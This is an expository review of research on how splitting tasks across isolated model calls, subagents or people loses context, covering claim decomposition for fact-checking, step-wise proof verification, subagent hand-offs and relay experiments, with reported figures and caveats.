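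A claim can also lose the conditions under which it holds. A tax deadline of April 15 applies in the United States, but a text about American taxes may not repeat this in every sentence. A comparison can lose the things being compared, as in "The new version is 20% faster", which identifies neither the product nor what it was compared with. Sometimes the main point is lost. Hu and colleagues quote a claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. When the claim was split, one of the pieces was "Other countries have proved something", which is surely true but too vague to help a fact-checker.

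Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. Adding everything known about the subject can do this, but it also adds new claims. For example, if a claim about a medal describes its subject as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby ...", it also states her birth date and club. If the date is wrong, or the available documents don't mention it, a checker will reject the whole claim, and a reader may conclude that the error concerns the medal.

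### Adding enough context and no more

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim molecular if it has only one interpretation when read alone and contains as little added information as possible. Among the set *M* of rewritings that preserve the meaning, they prefer the one that the most documents would fully support:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

*E(m)* is the set of documents that support every part of *m*. "Rugby player" is a better label for a man named Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys" because more documents about him will confirm that he is a rugby player.

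Nobody can count all those documents, so Gunjal and Durrett prompt GPT-4 Turbo twice instead. In the first prompt, the model considers whether it knows of several people with the same name and, if so, picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or birth year. In the second, it adds that detail from the original text to the claim.

One of their experiments measured the harm from adding too much context. They had a model add context to 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, with either a simple prompt or a more restrictive one from SAFE, an earlier system. When a rewritten claim contained more than one fact, a model wrote an article that supported the original fact but not an added one. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". An article that gave the release date but never called the album a compilation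 supported the original claim but not the rewritten one. After reviewing such cases by hand, they attributed failures to needless detail in 9.6% of all claims with the simple prompt and 1.7% with SAFE's.

The other experiment measured the harm from adding too little context. It checked 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name against Wikipedia articles about everyone with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and the supporting article was about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% without added context, 73.4% with SAFE's prompt, 74.7% with molecular claims and 76.2% with the simple prompt.

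Molecular claims were no more accurate than those from the simple prompt, and the gap between the two is within sampling error. The argument for molecular claims rests mainly on a manual review of 25 claims, in which 52% of the molecular versions were clear without needless detail, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt. No method did well on unsupported claims, where accuracy rose from 22.4% without added context to 38.8% with molecular claims.

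### Whether missing context would change the verdict

A claim can look incomplete and still be easy to check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) mentions a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. Here "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court. Another of the paper's examples, "John Smith supports government regulations", seems complete but comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A fact-checker who found Smith opposing regulation in health care might mark the claim false, although his position on health care doesn't contradict the original sentence.

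They therefore count missing context as a fault only if restoring it would change the outcome of the check. In their test, a model first writes the fullest version of the claim, adding all the context it can find in the source. Here the full version might specify that Smith expressed this support in the latest episode of a podcast about electric vehicles. If there is nothing to add, the test ends. Otherwise, the next step is to search the web separately for the short and full versions. A model then judges whether each set of search results supports its own version. If the short version has support, the model also judges whether the results for the short version support the full one.

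The table shows the seven possible outcomes and how often each occurred with Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method for extracting claims.

| Outcome | Share of claims (%) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| The claim already had all the context | 16.3 | Good |
| Both versions have support, and the short version's results support both | 47.6 | Good |
| Both have support, but the short version's results don't support the full one | 7.9 | Bad |
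| Only the short version's search finds support, but its results support both | 5.8 | Good |
| The short version has support and the full one has none | 6.5 | Bad |
| The full version has support and the short one has none | 5.0 | Bad |
| Neither has support | 10.8 | Good |

In the third outcome, the verdict is right for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence that calls Stephen Miller, the presidential adviser, the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could turn up a John Miller who designs buildings, which would confirm the claim with evidence about the wrong person.

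These figures come from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-4o did the extraction and judging, and Google supplied the search results. Claimify had good outcomes for 80.6% of claims, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for three earlier methods. Counting only cases where the verdict changed, the methods are even closer, at 11.5% for Claimify and 11.9% to 13.0% for the others. Some of those verdicts may have changed because a differently worded search returned different pages.

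Claimify did best in the first row, where the other methods had 10.4% to 13.2%. A claim in that row gets full credit even if much of its detail is unnecessary, so the test measures decontextualization but not minimality.

Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify differs from the other methods in how it handles ambiguity. One of their example sentences credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies saw progress in both fields, or that each saw progress in only one. If the surrounding text wouldn't lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Metropolitansky and Larson criticize Molecular Facts for making the model settle such questions from memory. Claimify usually brackets what it infers, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in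 the Middle East]", so a checker can see which words the model supplied.

The model that writes the claims can also lack context. Claimify works from a limited stretch of the answer. A bullet point such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" might be advice or a report of what some company does, and the line that introduces the list may be too far back to be included.

### When splitting helps a fact-checker

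Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting a text improves the final verdict. They divided each text into claims, searched for evidence on each, scored each claim with a checking model and combined the scores. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. VeriScore's prompt extracts only verifiable claims, while FactScore's divides the text as finely as possible.

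| Texts | Checker | Not split | VeriScore | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

They conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. The evidence for harm is stronger. With 382 Wikipedia claims and 184 ChatGPT answers, the two-point gains could easily be chance, but MiniCheck's nine-point loss is less likely to be.

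Their explanation is that smaller claims are easier to judge, but each one is a new opportunity for a bad search result or a badly written claim. Let *A* be the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, *k<sub>o</sub>* the complexity of the original and *k<sub>d</sub>* that of the parts. Let *e* be the error rate from a single search and *E* the combined error rate from all the searches and the splitting. Splitting helps when

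$$A(k_d)(1 - E) > A(k_o)(1 - e)$$

For example, if splitting raised *A* from 80% to 90% but also raised the error rate from 5% to 20%, overall accuracy would fall from 76% to 72%. A strong checker gains less from simpler claims, so the added errors are more likely to outweigh the benefit. GPT-4o mini accepted 79% of the correct ChatGPT answers when they were whole, but only 47% after FactScore divided them into almost nine claims each.

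Hu and colleagues provide better evidence that splitting can help. They assembled 3,000 texts, each containing one to nine single-sentence claims, and measured checking performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of supported texts a checker accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. For texts of six claims, F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.79 when a model divided them into two parts, then fell back to 0.68 with nine parts. For single claims, it fell steadily from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine parts.

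Much of the damage could be repaired. When a model reviewed FactScore's claims for missing context, vagueness and other faults, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0. But the reviewing model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so some of the gain may have come from undoing the split.

According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim improved performance only when each part came with its own evidence. Giving every part the same evidence for the whole claim did not help and sometimes hurt. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that how finely a claim should be split depends on the checker.

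Badly written claims may also be a smaller problem than they used to be. *VetScore* (2026) describes a manual check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions and the claims a model made from them. Eleven had faults. Five of these slightly changed the meaning, and two left a reference unresolved. Correcting the faults made little difference to the final scores.

### A false sentence in a valid proof

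The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes the opposite, that √2 = *p*/*q* for whole numbers *p* and *q* with no common factor. Then *p*² = 2*q*², so *p* is even. Writing *p* as 2*r* gives *q*² = 2*r*², so *q* is even too. Both are therefore divisible by 2, which contradicts the assumption that they have no common factor.

The standard proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 = *p*/*q* for some whole numbers *p* and *q*, then derives a contradiction. If an isolated call receives only that assumption and has to judge whether it is true, a capable model will correctly answer that it is false. A system that requires every step to be true would then reject a valid proof. The more mathematics the model knows, the more reliably this error will occur.

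*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reasoner may normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not in a proof of that fact. An isolated call that isn't given the goal of the proof could accept a circular step as common knowledge.

One remedy is to decontextualize the step by attaching the assumption to it. A checker can confirm "If √2 = *p*/*q* for whole numbers *p* and *q*, then *p*² = 2*q*²" without any other context. This makes steps longer, since a step that rests on three nested assumptions has to state all three.

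Another approach is to label each sentence's role. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which translates Euclid's proofs into a language that a computer can check, explicitly marks assumptions such as "AB is unequal to AC". Euclid also sometimes announces in the middle of a proof what he is about to show, and a reader can tell only from the surrounding sentences that he has not yet shown it. Whoever assigns the labels therefore needs the context that the isolated checker lacks.

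A step's label also has to come with a suitable test. *VeryTrace* (2026) sorts steps into assumptions, deductions and computations, and has a model check whether each assumption is consistent with the problem. A strict version of this check would reject the assumption in a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to conflict with the facts. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the model is given one assertion and its proof, along with the relevant context and established results, and judges only whether that proof works.

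### Checking a step against its premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had ChatGPT write its reasoning in a format they call Natural Program. The model numbers the facts in the question and, at each step, cites the facts and earlier steps it relies on. A separate call receives one step with only the cited premises and decides whether the step follows from them.

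They tested this on 50 valid and 50 flawed pieces of reasoning from each of six sets of problems.

| What the checking call receives | Valid reasoning accepted (%) | Flawed reasoning rejected (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the reasoning at once | 97 | 7 | 52 |
| One step with all available premises | 66 | 48 | 57 |
| One step with its cited premises | 85 | 54 | 69 |
| One step with its cited premises, but no worked example in the prompt | 75 | 31 | 53 |

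When ChatGPT could see all the reasoning, it approved nearly everything. The second and third rows differ only in whether premises were withheld, and withholding them raised accuracy by 12 points. This is one of the cleaner results in favor of giving a model less context. But removing the worked example from the prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of premises.

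The method did no better than chance at checking last-letter joining, the task on which least-to-most prompting had done well. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because every step in that task depends on all the previous ones, so hardly anything is irrelevant.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on seven newer models, but had the checking model find the premises itself. The paper defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone could verify it. On solutions to school math problems, GPT-4o classified 79.8% of steps correctly with this method, compared with 68.5% when it saw the question and everything up to that step. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 81.9% and 71.4%.

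Less context also made the models reject more correct steps. On correct solutions to harder competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and the smallest Llama model's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. On competition problems overall, the smallest Llama model did better with the full context.

Withholding text explains only part of the gain. In solutions to the school problems that had gone wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 55.1% on steps that contained their own error, and from 13.2% to 44.9% on valid steps that built on an earlier mistake. The premise-based method finds this second group with a program that traces the links back from each step the model accepted and marks the step if any of its premises is wrong. The program could apply the same rule to verdicts from a model that had seen all the text, so the largest improvement may come more from the map of premises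 than from isolation.

### Steps that are likely one by one

A checker can also keep the most trustworthy steps and delete the rest. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto divides a model's answer into claims and removes those with low confidence scores. Rubin-Toles and colleagues argue that this suits biographies, where one fact seldom depends on another, but not arguments. In one of their examples, the method deleted a step that calculated the slope of a line a second way but kept the next step, which begins "Setting these equal". None of the remaining steps was false, but a reader could no longer tell which expressions were being set equal.

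"Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality" proposes a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each claim in an ordered list to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph linking each claim to the claims it depends on. The method then keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on, directly or indirectly.

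To choose how risky a claim may be, people first judge a sample of filtered solutions. The program sets its threshold from these so that, for new problems of the same kind,

$$P(\text{the remaining claims are coherently factual}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where *α* is an error rate that the user picks. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims. An empty answer would satisfy the inequality too, so the share of claims that survive matters as much as the guarantee.

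Coherent fragments were also more useful to a model. GPT's original solutions were wrong on 28% of questions. When GPT received its own filtered solution and filled in the gaps, the error rate fell to 10% with the coherent filter and 26% with the claim-by-claim filter, both with *α* at 0.05. The advantage was smaller with looser filtering. With *α* at 0.15, the error rates were 14% and 19%.

GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. For biographies, the graphs made no sense, and some claims depended on each other circularly. Proofs by contradiction also fit the definition awkwardly, because an assumption such as √2 = *p*/*q* can't be deduced from anything, so each later claim would have to include it as a condition.

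### Who chooses the premises

In Natural Program, the model being checked cites its own premises. In one case, it correctly calculated April's rainfall from two facts, that March had 0.81 inches and that April had 0.35 inches less. But it cited only the second fact, and the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count the rejection as a success because the citation was wrong. If only the answer matters, however, context loss caused the checker to reject a correct step.

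Mukherjee and colleagues have a call that sees all the reasoning up to a step choose that step's premises. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in the school problems and 90% in the competition problems. An unnecessary premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a correct step look unfounded. If a model finds each premise with 90% probability and its misses are independent, it will find all three premises of a step only 73% of the time. Even so, replacing GPT-4o's choices with reference premises improved its checking by at most 3.5 points on the four sets of problems, and on one set they did slightly worse. OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference premises, and the researchers disagreed with it on 4 of the 71 they inspected.

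Premises can also be chosen with less context, by asking the model about one pair of steps at a time whether the earlier is a premise of the later. On correct solutions to school problems, GPT-4o found 99% of the premises this way, but only 75% of the steps it picked were real premises, compared with 89% when it had more context. It often included steps that mattered only indirectly. The pairwise method also needed many more calls.

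An omission that makes a bad step look good is more dangerous than the errors described so far, which mostly lead to false alarms that somebody can investigate. Omissions shouldn't have this effect in mathematics, because a conclusion that follows from some true statements still follows when others are added. Rubin-Toles and colleagues explicitly assume a version of this principle.

Everyday reasoning often breaks that rule. A 30-day limit and a delay of 40 days imply that it is too late to return the coat, until someone adds the December exception. A checker that received only those two premises would approve the step, and it could not detect the missing exception however well it judged whether one statement follows from others. Ling and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a model is asked how many pennies Melanie has and converts her quarters into pennies as well. The step cites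 only what Melanie had at the start. The arithmetic is correct, and the checker fails to detect that the question is about coins rather than their value. Researchers have tested premise-based checking mostly on mathematics, so its published accuracy is little guide to how often it would miss an omitted exception.

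## Hand-offs between agents and subagents in 2025 and 2026

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many calls, using tools such as a file editor or a search engine. A record of what it has done builds up in its context. Many systems now let this main agent hand part of the job to a subagent, which is a run of the same or another model with a context of its own. The main agent writes instructions, the subagent may make dozens of calls, and a short report comes back. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *RobotUse*, a paper on robot control, write the exchange as

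$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus (g_i, \rho(h_i))$$

Here *H<sub>i</sub>* is the main agent's record before hand-off *i*, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the instructions, *h<sub>i</sub>* is everything that happens in the subagent's context, and *ρ*(*h<sub>i</sub>*) is the report. The symbol ⊕ means that the system appends the instructions and the report to the record. Context loss can occur when *g<sub>i</sub>* omits something from *H<sub>i</sub>* that the subagent needs, or when the report omits something from *h<sub>i</sub>* that the main agent needs.

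In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, each isolated call answered one short question, so the 3.8-point loss is a poor guide to the loss on the larger jobs given to subagents. A subagent needs much more context, but it can often look up a missing fact in a file.

### A field name lost on the way in

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses. In the paper's own system, a main agent interviews a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a coding subagent. The subagent receives only the instructions written for that call and any files in a shared workspace. For some tasks it needs the exact name of the field in which documents arrive, `file_data`, which is in the main agent's instructions. If the subagent isn't given this name and guesses another, the finished program runs but never reads the document.

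In 29 of 292 builds, the main agent had the field name but never passed it to the subagent. One of these builds was for a program to find policy violations in a contract. The main agent wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input", and the subagent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`. The program scored 0.37. A sibling build whose instructions mentioned decoding the "file data" scored 0.50.

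Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred in the 42 builds of this compliance-review task. In a task about recorded customer calls, the specification itself included the instruction to decode `file_data` to read the transcript, and only one of 42 builds lost the name.

Compliance builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest. Much of this gap may reflect the models' general ability. Each of the seven models made six compliance builds. Two strong models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the name, so they made 12 of the 18 builds that kept it. All 24 builds that lost it came from the other five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which struggled to produce a working program at all.

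There is better evidence that the hand-off caused the losses themselves. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost the name in 8 of 36 builds that involved attachments. The same models never failed to read an attachment in 36 builds with their developers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the interface file also writes the code. These tools differ in other ways too. As a remedy, Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the interface specification as a file.

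The count of 29 is a minimum because it covers only a detail that a program could search for. Lost business rules or customer answers are harder to detect. Some information also never reached the main agent. Opus 5 got 65% of the relevant requirements from the simulated customer, the most of any model, while people got 83%. Giving Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the full specification at the start raised their scores by 7 to 20 points in four comparisons, but the researchers did not test whether this exceeded the normal variation between builds.

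### A short answer that arrived without its subject

*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about very long documents. A lead agent receives the question but never the document. It sends a query to many subagents at once. Each subagent reads one chunk of the document and either returns a finding or abstains. The lead agent can then send further queries based on the findings.

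In one question, the lead agent had to identify the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia. It learned from its first query that Elene was the daughter of Heraclius II and the mother of Solomon II of Imereti. Its second query, "husband of Princess Elene Of Georgia", omitted those details. A subagent whose chunk was about Grand Duchess Elena Vladimirovna of Russia replied, "Her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark." Another subagent reported that Solomon II was the son of Prince Archil of Imereti and his wife Helene, daughter of Heraclius II. Helene is another form of Elene, so the correct answer was Prince Archil, but the lead agent chose Prince Nicholas.

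The query left out Elene's father and son, who would have made it easier to tell the two women apart. The report didn't say whom "her" referred to, so the lead agent had no way to check it against the source. Context loss doesn't fully explain the error, though. The query did mention Georgia, which should have made the first subagent hesitate. The lead agent also had enough information from the other subagent to work out the right answer, but it chose a reply that looked direct over one that required an inference.

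In another case, the question was who flew the aircraft L'Oiseau Blanc. One subagent answered with the artist Jean Metzinger, after reading about a painting called L'Oiseau bleu. This time the quoted evidence included the painting's title, and the lead agent rejected the answer and asked more questions. The two cases used lead agents of different sizes, so the evidence may not fully explain the different outcomes. Li and colleagues call the failure occasional but don't report how often it happens.

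Overall, the system did better when each subagent had less to read. The researchers compared the usual version, in which each subagent read a chunk of up to 4,096 tokens, with one in which a single subagent read the whole document. The same lead agent directed both, and all the models had 4 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of HotpotQA questions answered correctly.

| Document length (tokens) | One subagent reads everything | Each subagent reads one chunk | Gain |
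|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 1.8 |
| 56,000 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 1.8 |
| 112,000 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| 224,000 | 71.1 | 83.1 | 12.0 |
| 448,000 | 56.8 | 83.1 | 26.3 |
| 896,000 | 53.1 | 85.4 | 32.3 |

The test had only 128 questions at each length, so the gains on shorter documents could be due to chance. The largest gains may overstate the benefit, because the two longest documents exceeded the length that the model normally supports and the researchers had trained the lead agent to work with short chunks. On another set of questions, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro read whole documents and did better than the 9-billion-parameter version of PARSER up to 112,000 tokens, but worse from 224,000 tokens on.

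### How irrelevant text shortens reasoning

Long contexts can make a model miss relevant facts and can also change how it reasons about a problem it has in full. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They presented each problem alone, after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays, or together with a second, unrelated problem.

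| Model | Problem alone (% correct) | After Shakespeare (% correct) | Two problems together (% correct) | Change in reasoning length after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 62.4 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 52.8 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 67.0 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.0 | −21% |

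The researchers read a sample of the models' reasoning and found only brief remarks that the Shakespeare passage was irrelevant, so the models did not seem confused by it. The models reached a first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual and then did much less checking.

A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the earlier reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again. With no irrelevant text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within that stretch 21% of the time. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens, it did so 46% of the time, and words such as "wait" and "but" became less common. Because the earlier reasoning was identical in both cases, the irrelevant text must have made the model more likely to stop.

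A page of Shakespeare would neither help nor harm an ideal reasoner in Good's theorem, but it hurt these models' performance. For the two models tested in more detail, it did so mainly on medium and hard problems. But shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy much. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less when it had already answered another question in the same conversation, yet its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

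The experiment suggests that a subagent with a short context might check its work more thoroughly than a main agent late in a long job. However, Rodionov and colleagues did not test subagents, and an agent's own notes are usually harder to dismiss as irrelevant than the Shakespeare text in their experiment.

### One long conversation or several short ones

*RobotUse* compares its full system, in which a main agent delegates to subagents, with a single agent that does all the work in one continuous conversation. Both use the same model, tools and role instructions. In the full system, the main agent gives a subagent a subgoal, such as picking up a box. The subagent looks at camera images, tries and corrects its movements, and reports the outcome and the reason for it, any unresolved problems and a current image. Both versions attempted each of 40 simulated tasks three times.

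The version with subagents succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts (45.0%) and the single agent in 49 (40.8%). Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 8 points worse with subagents to about 17 points better, so the experiment doesn't show that subagents improved success. Both versions made about 41 model calls per attempt, but the single agent processed 2.9 million tokens per attempt, against 0.6 million with subagents, and cost 2.4 times as much. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the short reports lowered success. The current image probably helped, because it let the main agent compare the report with the scene.

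Navale (2026), in *MoE-Context*, reports a larger difference from a much smaller experiment. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had to look up values in a made-up collection of eight settings files and eight test logs. On two-part questions, one call with the whole collection answered 4 of 30 correctly, while separate lookups that each saw one file answered 12. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but it comes from one weak model and one artificial task. The separate lookups were right 38 times out of 60. If two lookups succeed independently, both should be right in

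$$30 \times \left(\frac{38}{60}\right)^2 \approx 12$$

of the 30 questions, which matches the result. So the remaining errors probably arose in the lookups rather than in combining the answers.

The benefit depended on choosing the right file. On 120 single questions, the model answered 93 correctly when it saw everything and 119 when it saw only the file it needed. When it had to choose the file itself, it answered 80 correctly. A keyword search chose the right file every time, but the names in the questions made this unusually easy.

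Navale also found that when a failed attempt stayed in the context, the model copied the earlier wrong value in 26 of 30 cases. Hiding the attempt but leaving a one-line note about it reduced this to 5 cases, and in all 5 the note contained the wrong value. Hiding the note as well reduced it to zero. A summary can therefore carry an error into a context that was supposed to be free of it, as a yes-or-no check question did in Chain-of-Verification.

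People also use new sessions to have a model review finished work without the conversation that produced it. The evidence that this helps has weakened. *Cross-Context Review* tested it on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. In the paper's revised version, a fresh session scored 28.6 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, which was not significantly different from the 27.1 for a single review in the original session (*p* = 0.26). The fresh session beat a second review in the same session, which scored 21.7.

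Even these figures should be read with caution. The revision excludes one run because 92% of its supposed findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The same model's other records contain no raw output to check them against. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, notes that the fresh session lacked both the original request and the conversation, so the comparison changed two things at once.

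### A million steps, each with its own calls

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle so that each model call chose only one move. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next step. The system made every move correctly.

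Short contexts alone could not have achieved this. If a model makes one error in every thousand moves, its chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake is about 10<sup>−456</sup>. The researchers therefore sampled several answers for every move and accepted one only when it was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent and wrong answers all agree, the chance of getting all *s* moves right is

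$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With *p* = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of success and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The researchers used a lead of three. They also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and tended to repeat the same errors.

Splitting the task made the voting practical, since several calls can easily agree on one move but rarely on a sequence of thousands. The experiment doesn't measure how much the short context itself improved each answer. Measuring that would have required running the same voting with the full history of moves in every call.

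Context loss was not a problem because the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy together determine the next move. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and they leave open how a system could find an equally good division for other tasks.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed recursive language models, which leave more of that division to the model. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, the long input stays outside the model's context, and the model inspects it with code and calls itself on the parts. Code can copy a passage word for word, which avoids the kind of paraphrase that lost the field name in *AppSci-Bench*. But the model still has to choose what to copy before it has read everything, and each further level of calls is another chance to leave something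 out.

A related test in *PARSER* used subagents that search text with command-line tools instead of reading all of it. They answered 84.7% of questions correctly when a lead agent directed them, compared with 75.6% for a single agent using the same tools. The lead agent had been trained for its role, which gave it an advantage.

### Which tasks suit a separate context

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, compared two ways of using the same skill packages on 64 long tasks. A skill package is a folder of guidance and scripts for a particular kind of job. The main agent either loaded the guidance into its own context or handed the job to a subagent that started with that guidance.

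With human-written packages, a single context matched or outperformed subagents for every model tested. These packages contained useful knowledge but rarely specified what the subagent should receive or return. The researchers then produced packages that specified both and gave a step-by-step procedure. With these, subagents outperformed a single context, especially when the model was small. Their advantage also held up better as the researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the main agent's context.

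The new packages differed from the old ones in more than their stated inputs and outputs. They also contained procedures known to work, because the researchers had derived them from successful attempts at the same tasks. It isn't clear how much each change contributed. Still, the result fits the other experiments. A separate context works well when the caller can list everything the job requires, as in the Towers of Hanoi. In the compliance builds, the main agent was told in its guidelines to "include relevant context" but not that this had to include the exact field names.

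The benefit of separate calls also depends on the amount of unrelated text. *PARSER* gained little from chunks when the document was short. Subagents also add tokens because the main agent must repeat information it already has. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, this repetition made subagents use more tokens in total, but in *RobotUse* they used far fewer because the single agent had to process a long history of images and corrections at every call.

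A third consideration is whether the main agent can judge the result without the details behind it. An image of the table is enough to show whether the robot has picked up the box, but the sentence about Prince Nicholas didn't indicate which woman it described.

The choice matters less with stronger models because both options have smaller drawbacks. Opus 5 never lost the field name, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could read fairly long documents without help.

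A precise list of inputs does not correct a bad division of the task. In the coat example, the call that made the comparison received both numbers it needed, but the model still wrongly refused the refund.

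## How people work from isolated pieces

People given only part of a task make many of the same mistakes as models in isolated calls. They overlook missing evidence and misread quotations whose meaning depends on the rest of the text. Unlike models, they also read slowly, so they may not have time to use the context even when they have all of it, and they can't forget one item before starting the next.

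### Ten minutes each on a program

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes a relay that Ought ran for 103 volunteer programmers from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The first player received only the problem, while later players also received a shared document of notes and the code so far.

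Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of work, the relay players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range estimated for one player. But some problems got far more time than others, and only 25 had chains of more than five players. The organizers think the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they made no rigorous comparison, and practiced players might have done better.

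The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. One faulty line of code stayed in the program to the end and probably contributed to the failure. The later players had access to that line, so this was not context loss. But to find the fault, a player had to understand both a complex problem and a long program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, an earlier player had asked for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which this player could write without understanding the rest. Other players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

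### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a later experiment that more closely resembled isolated model calls. It tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. According to Evans, the aim was to learn whether debate and related approaches to AI alignment were viable.

An expert, an Ought employee, read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using a few subclaims backed by short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument.

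Some judges received one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming that all the subclaims were true. None of the judges saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and the argument failed if any step failed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
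|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the cut-off for each row after seeing the results, which inflates the figures. With another cut-off, accuracy in the last row also drops to 55%. The last two rows are too close to show that splitting the argument helped, and some judges in the last row had more text to read.

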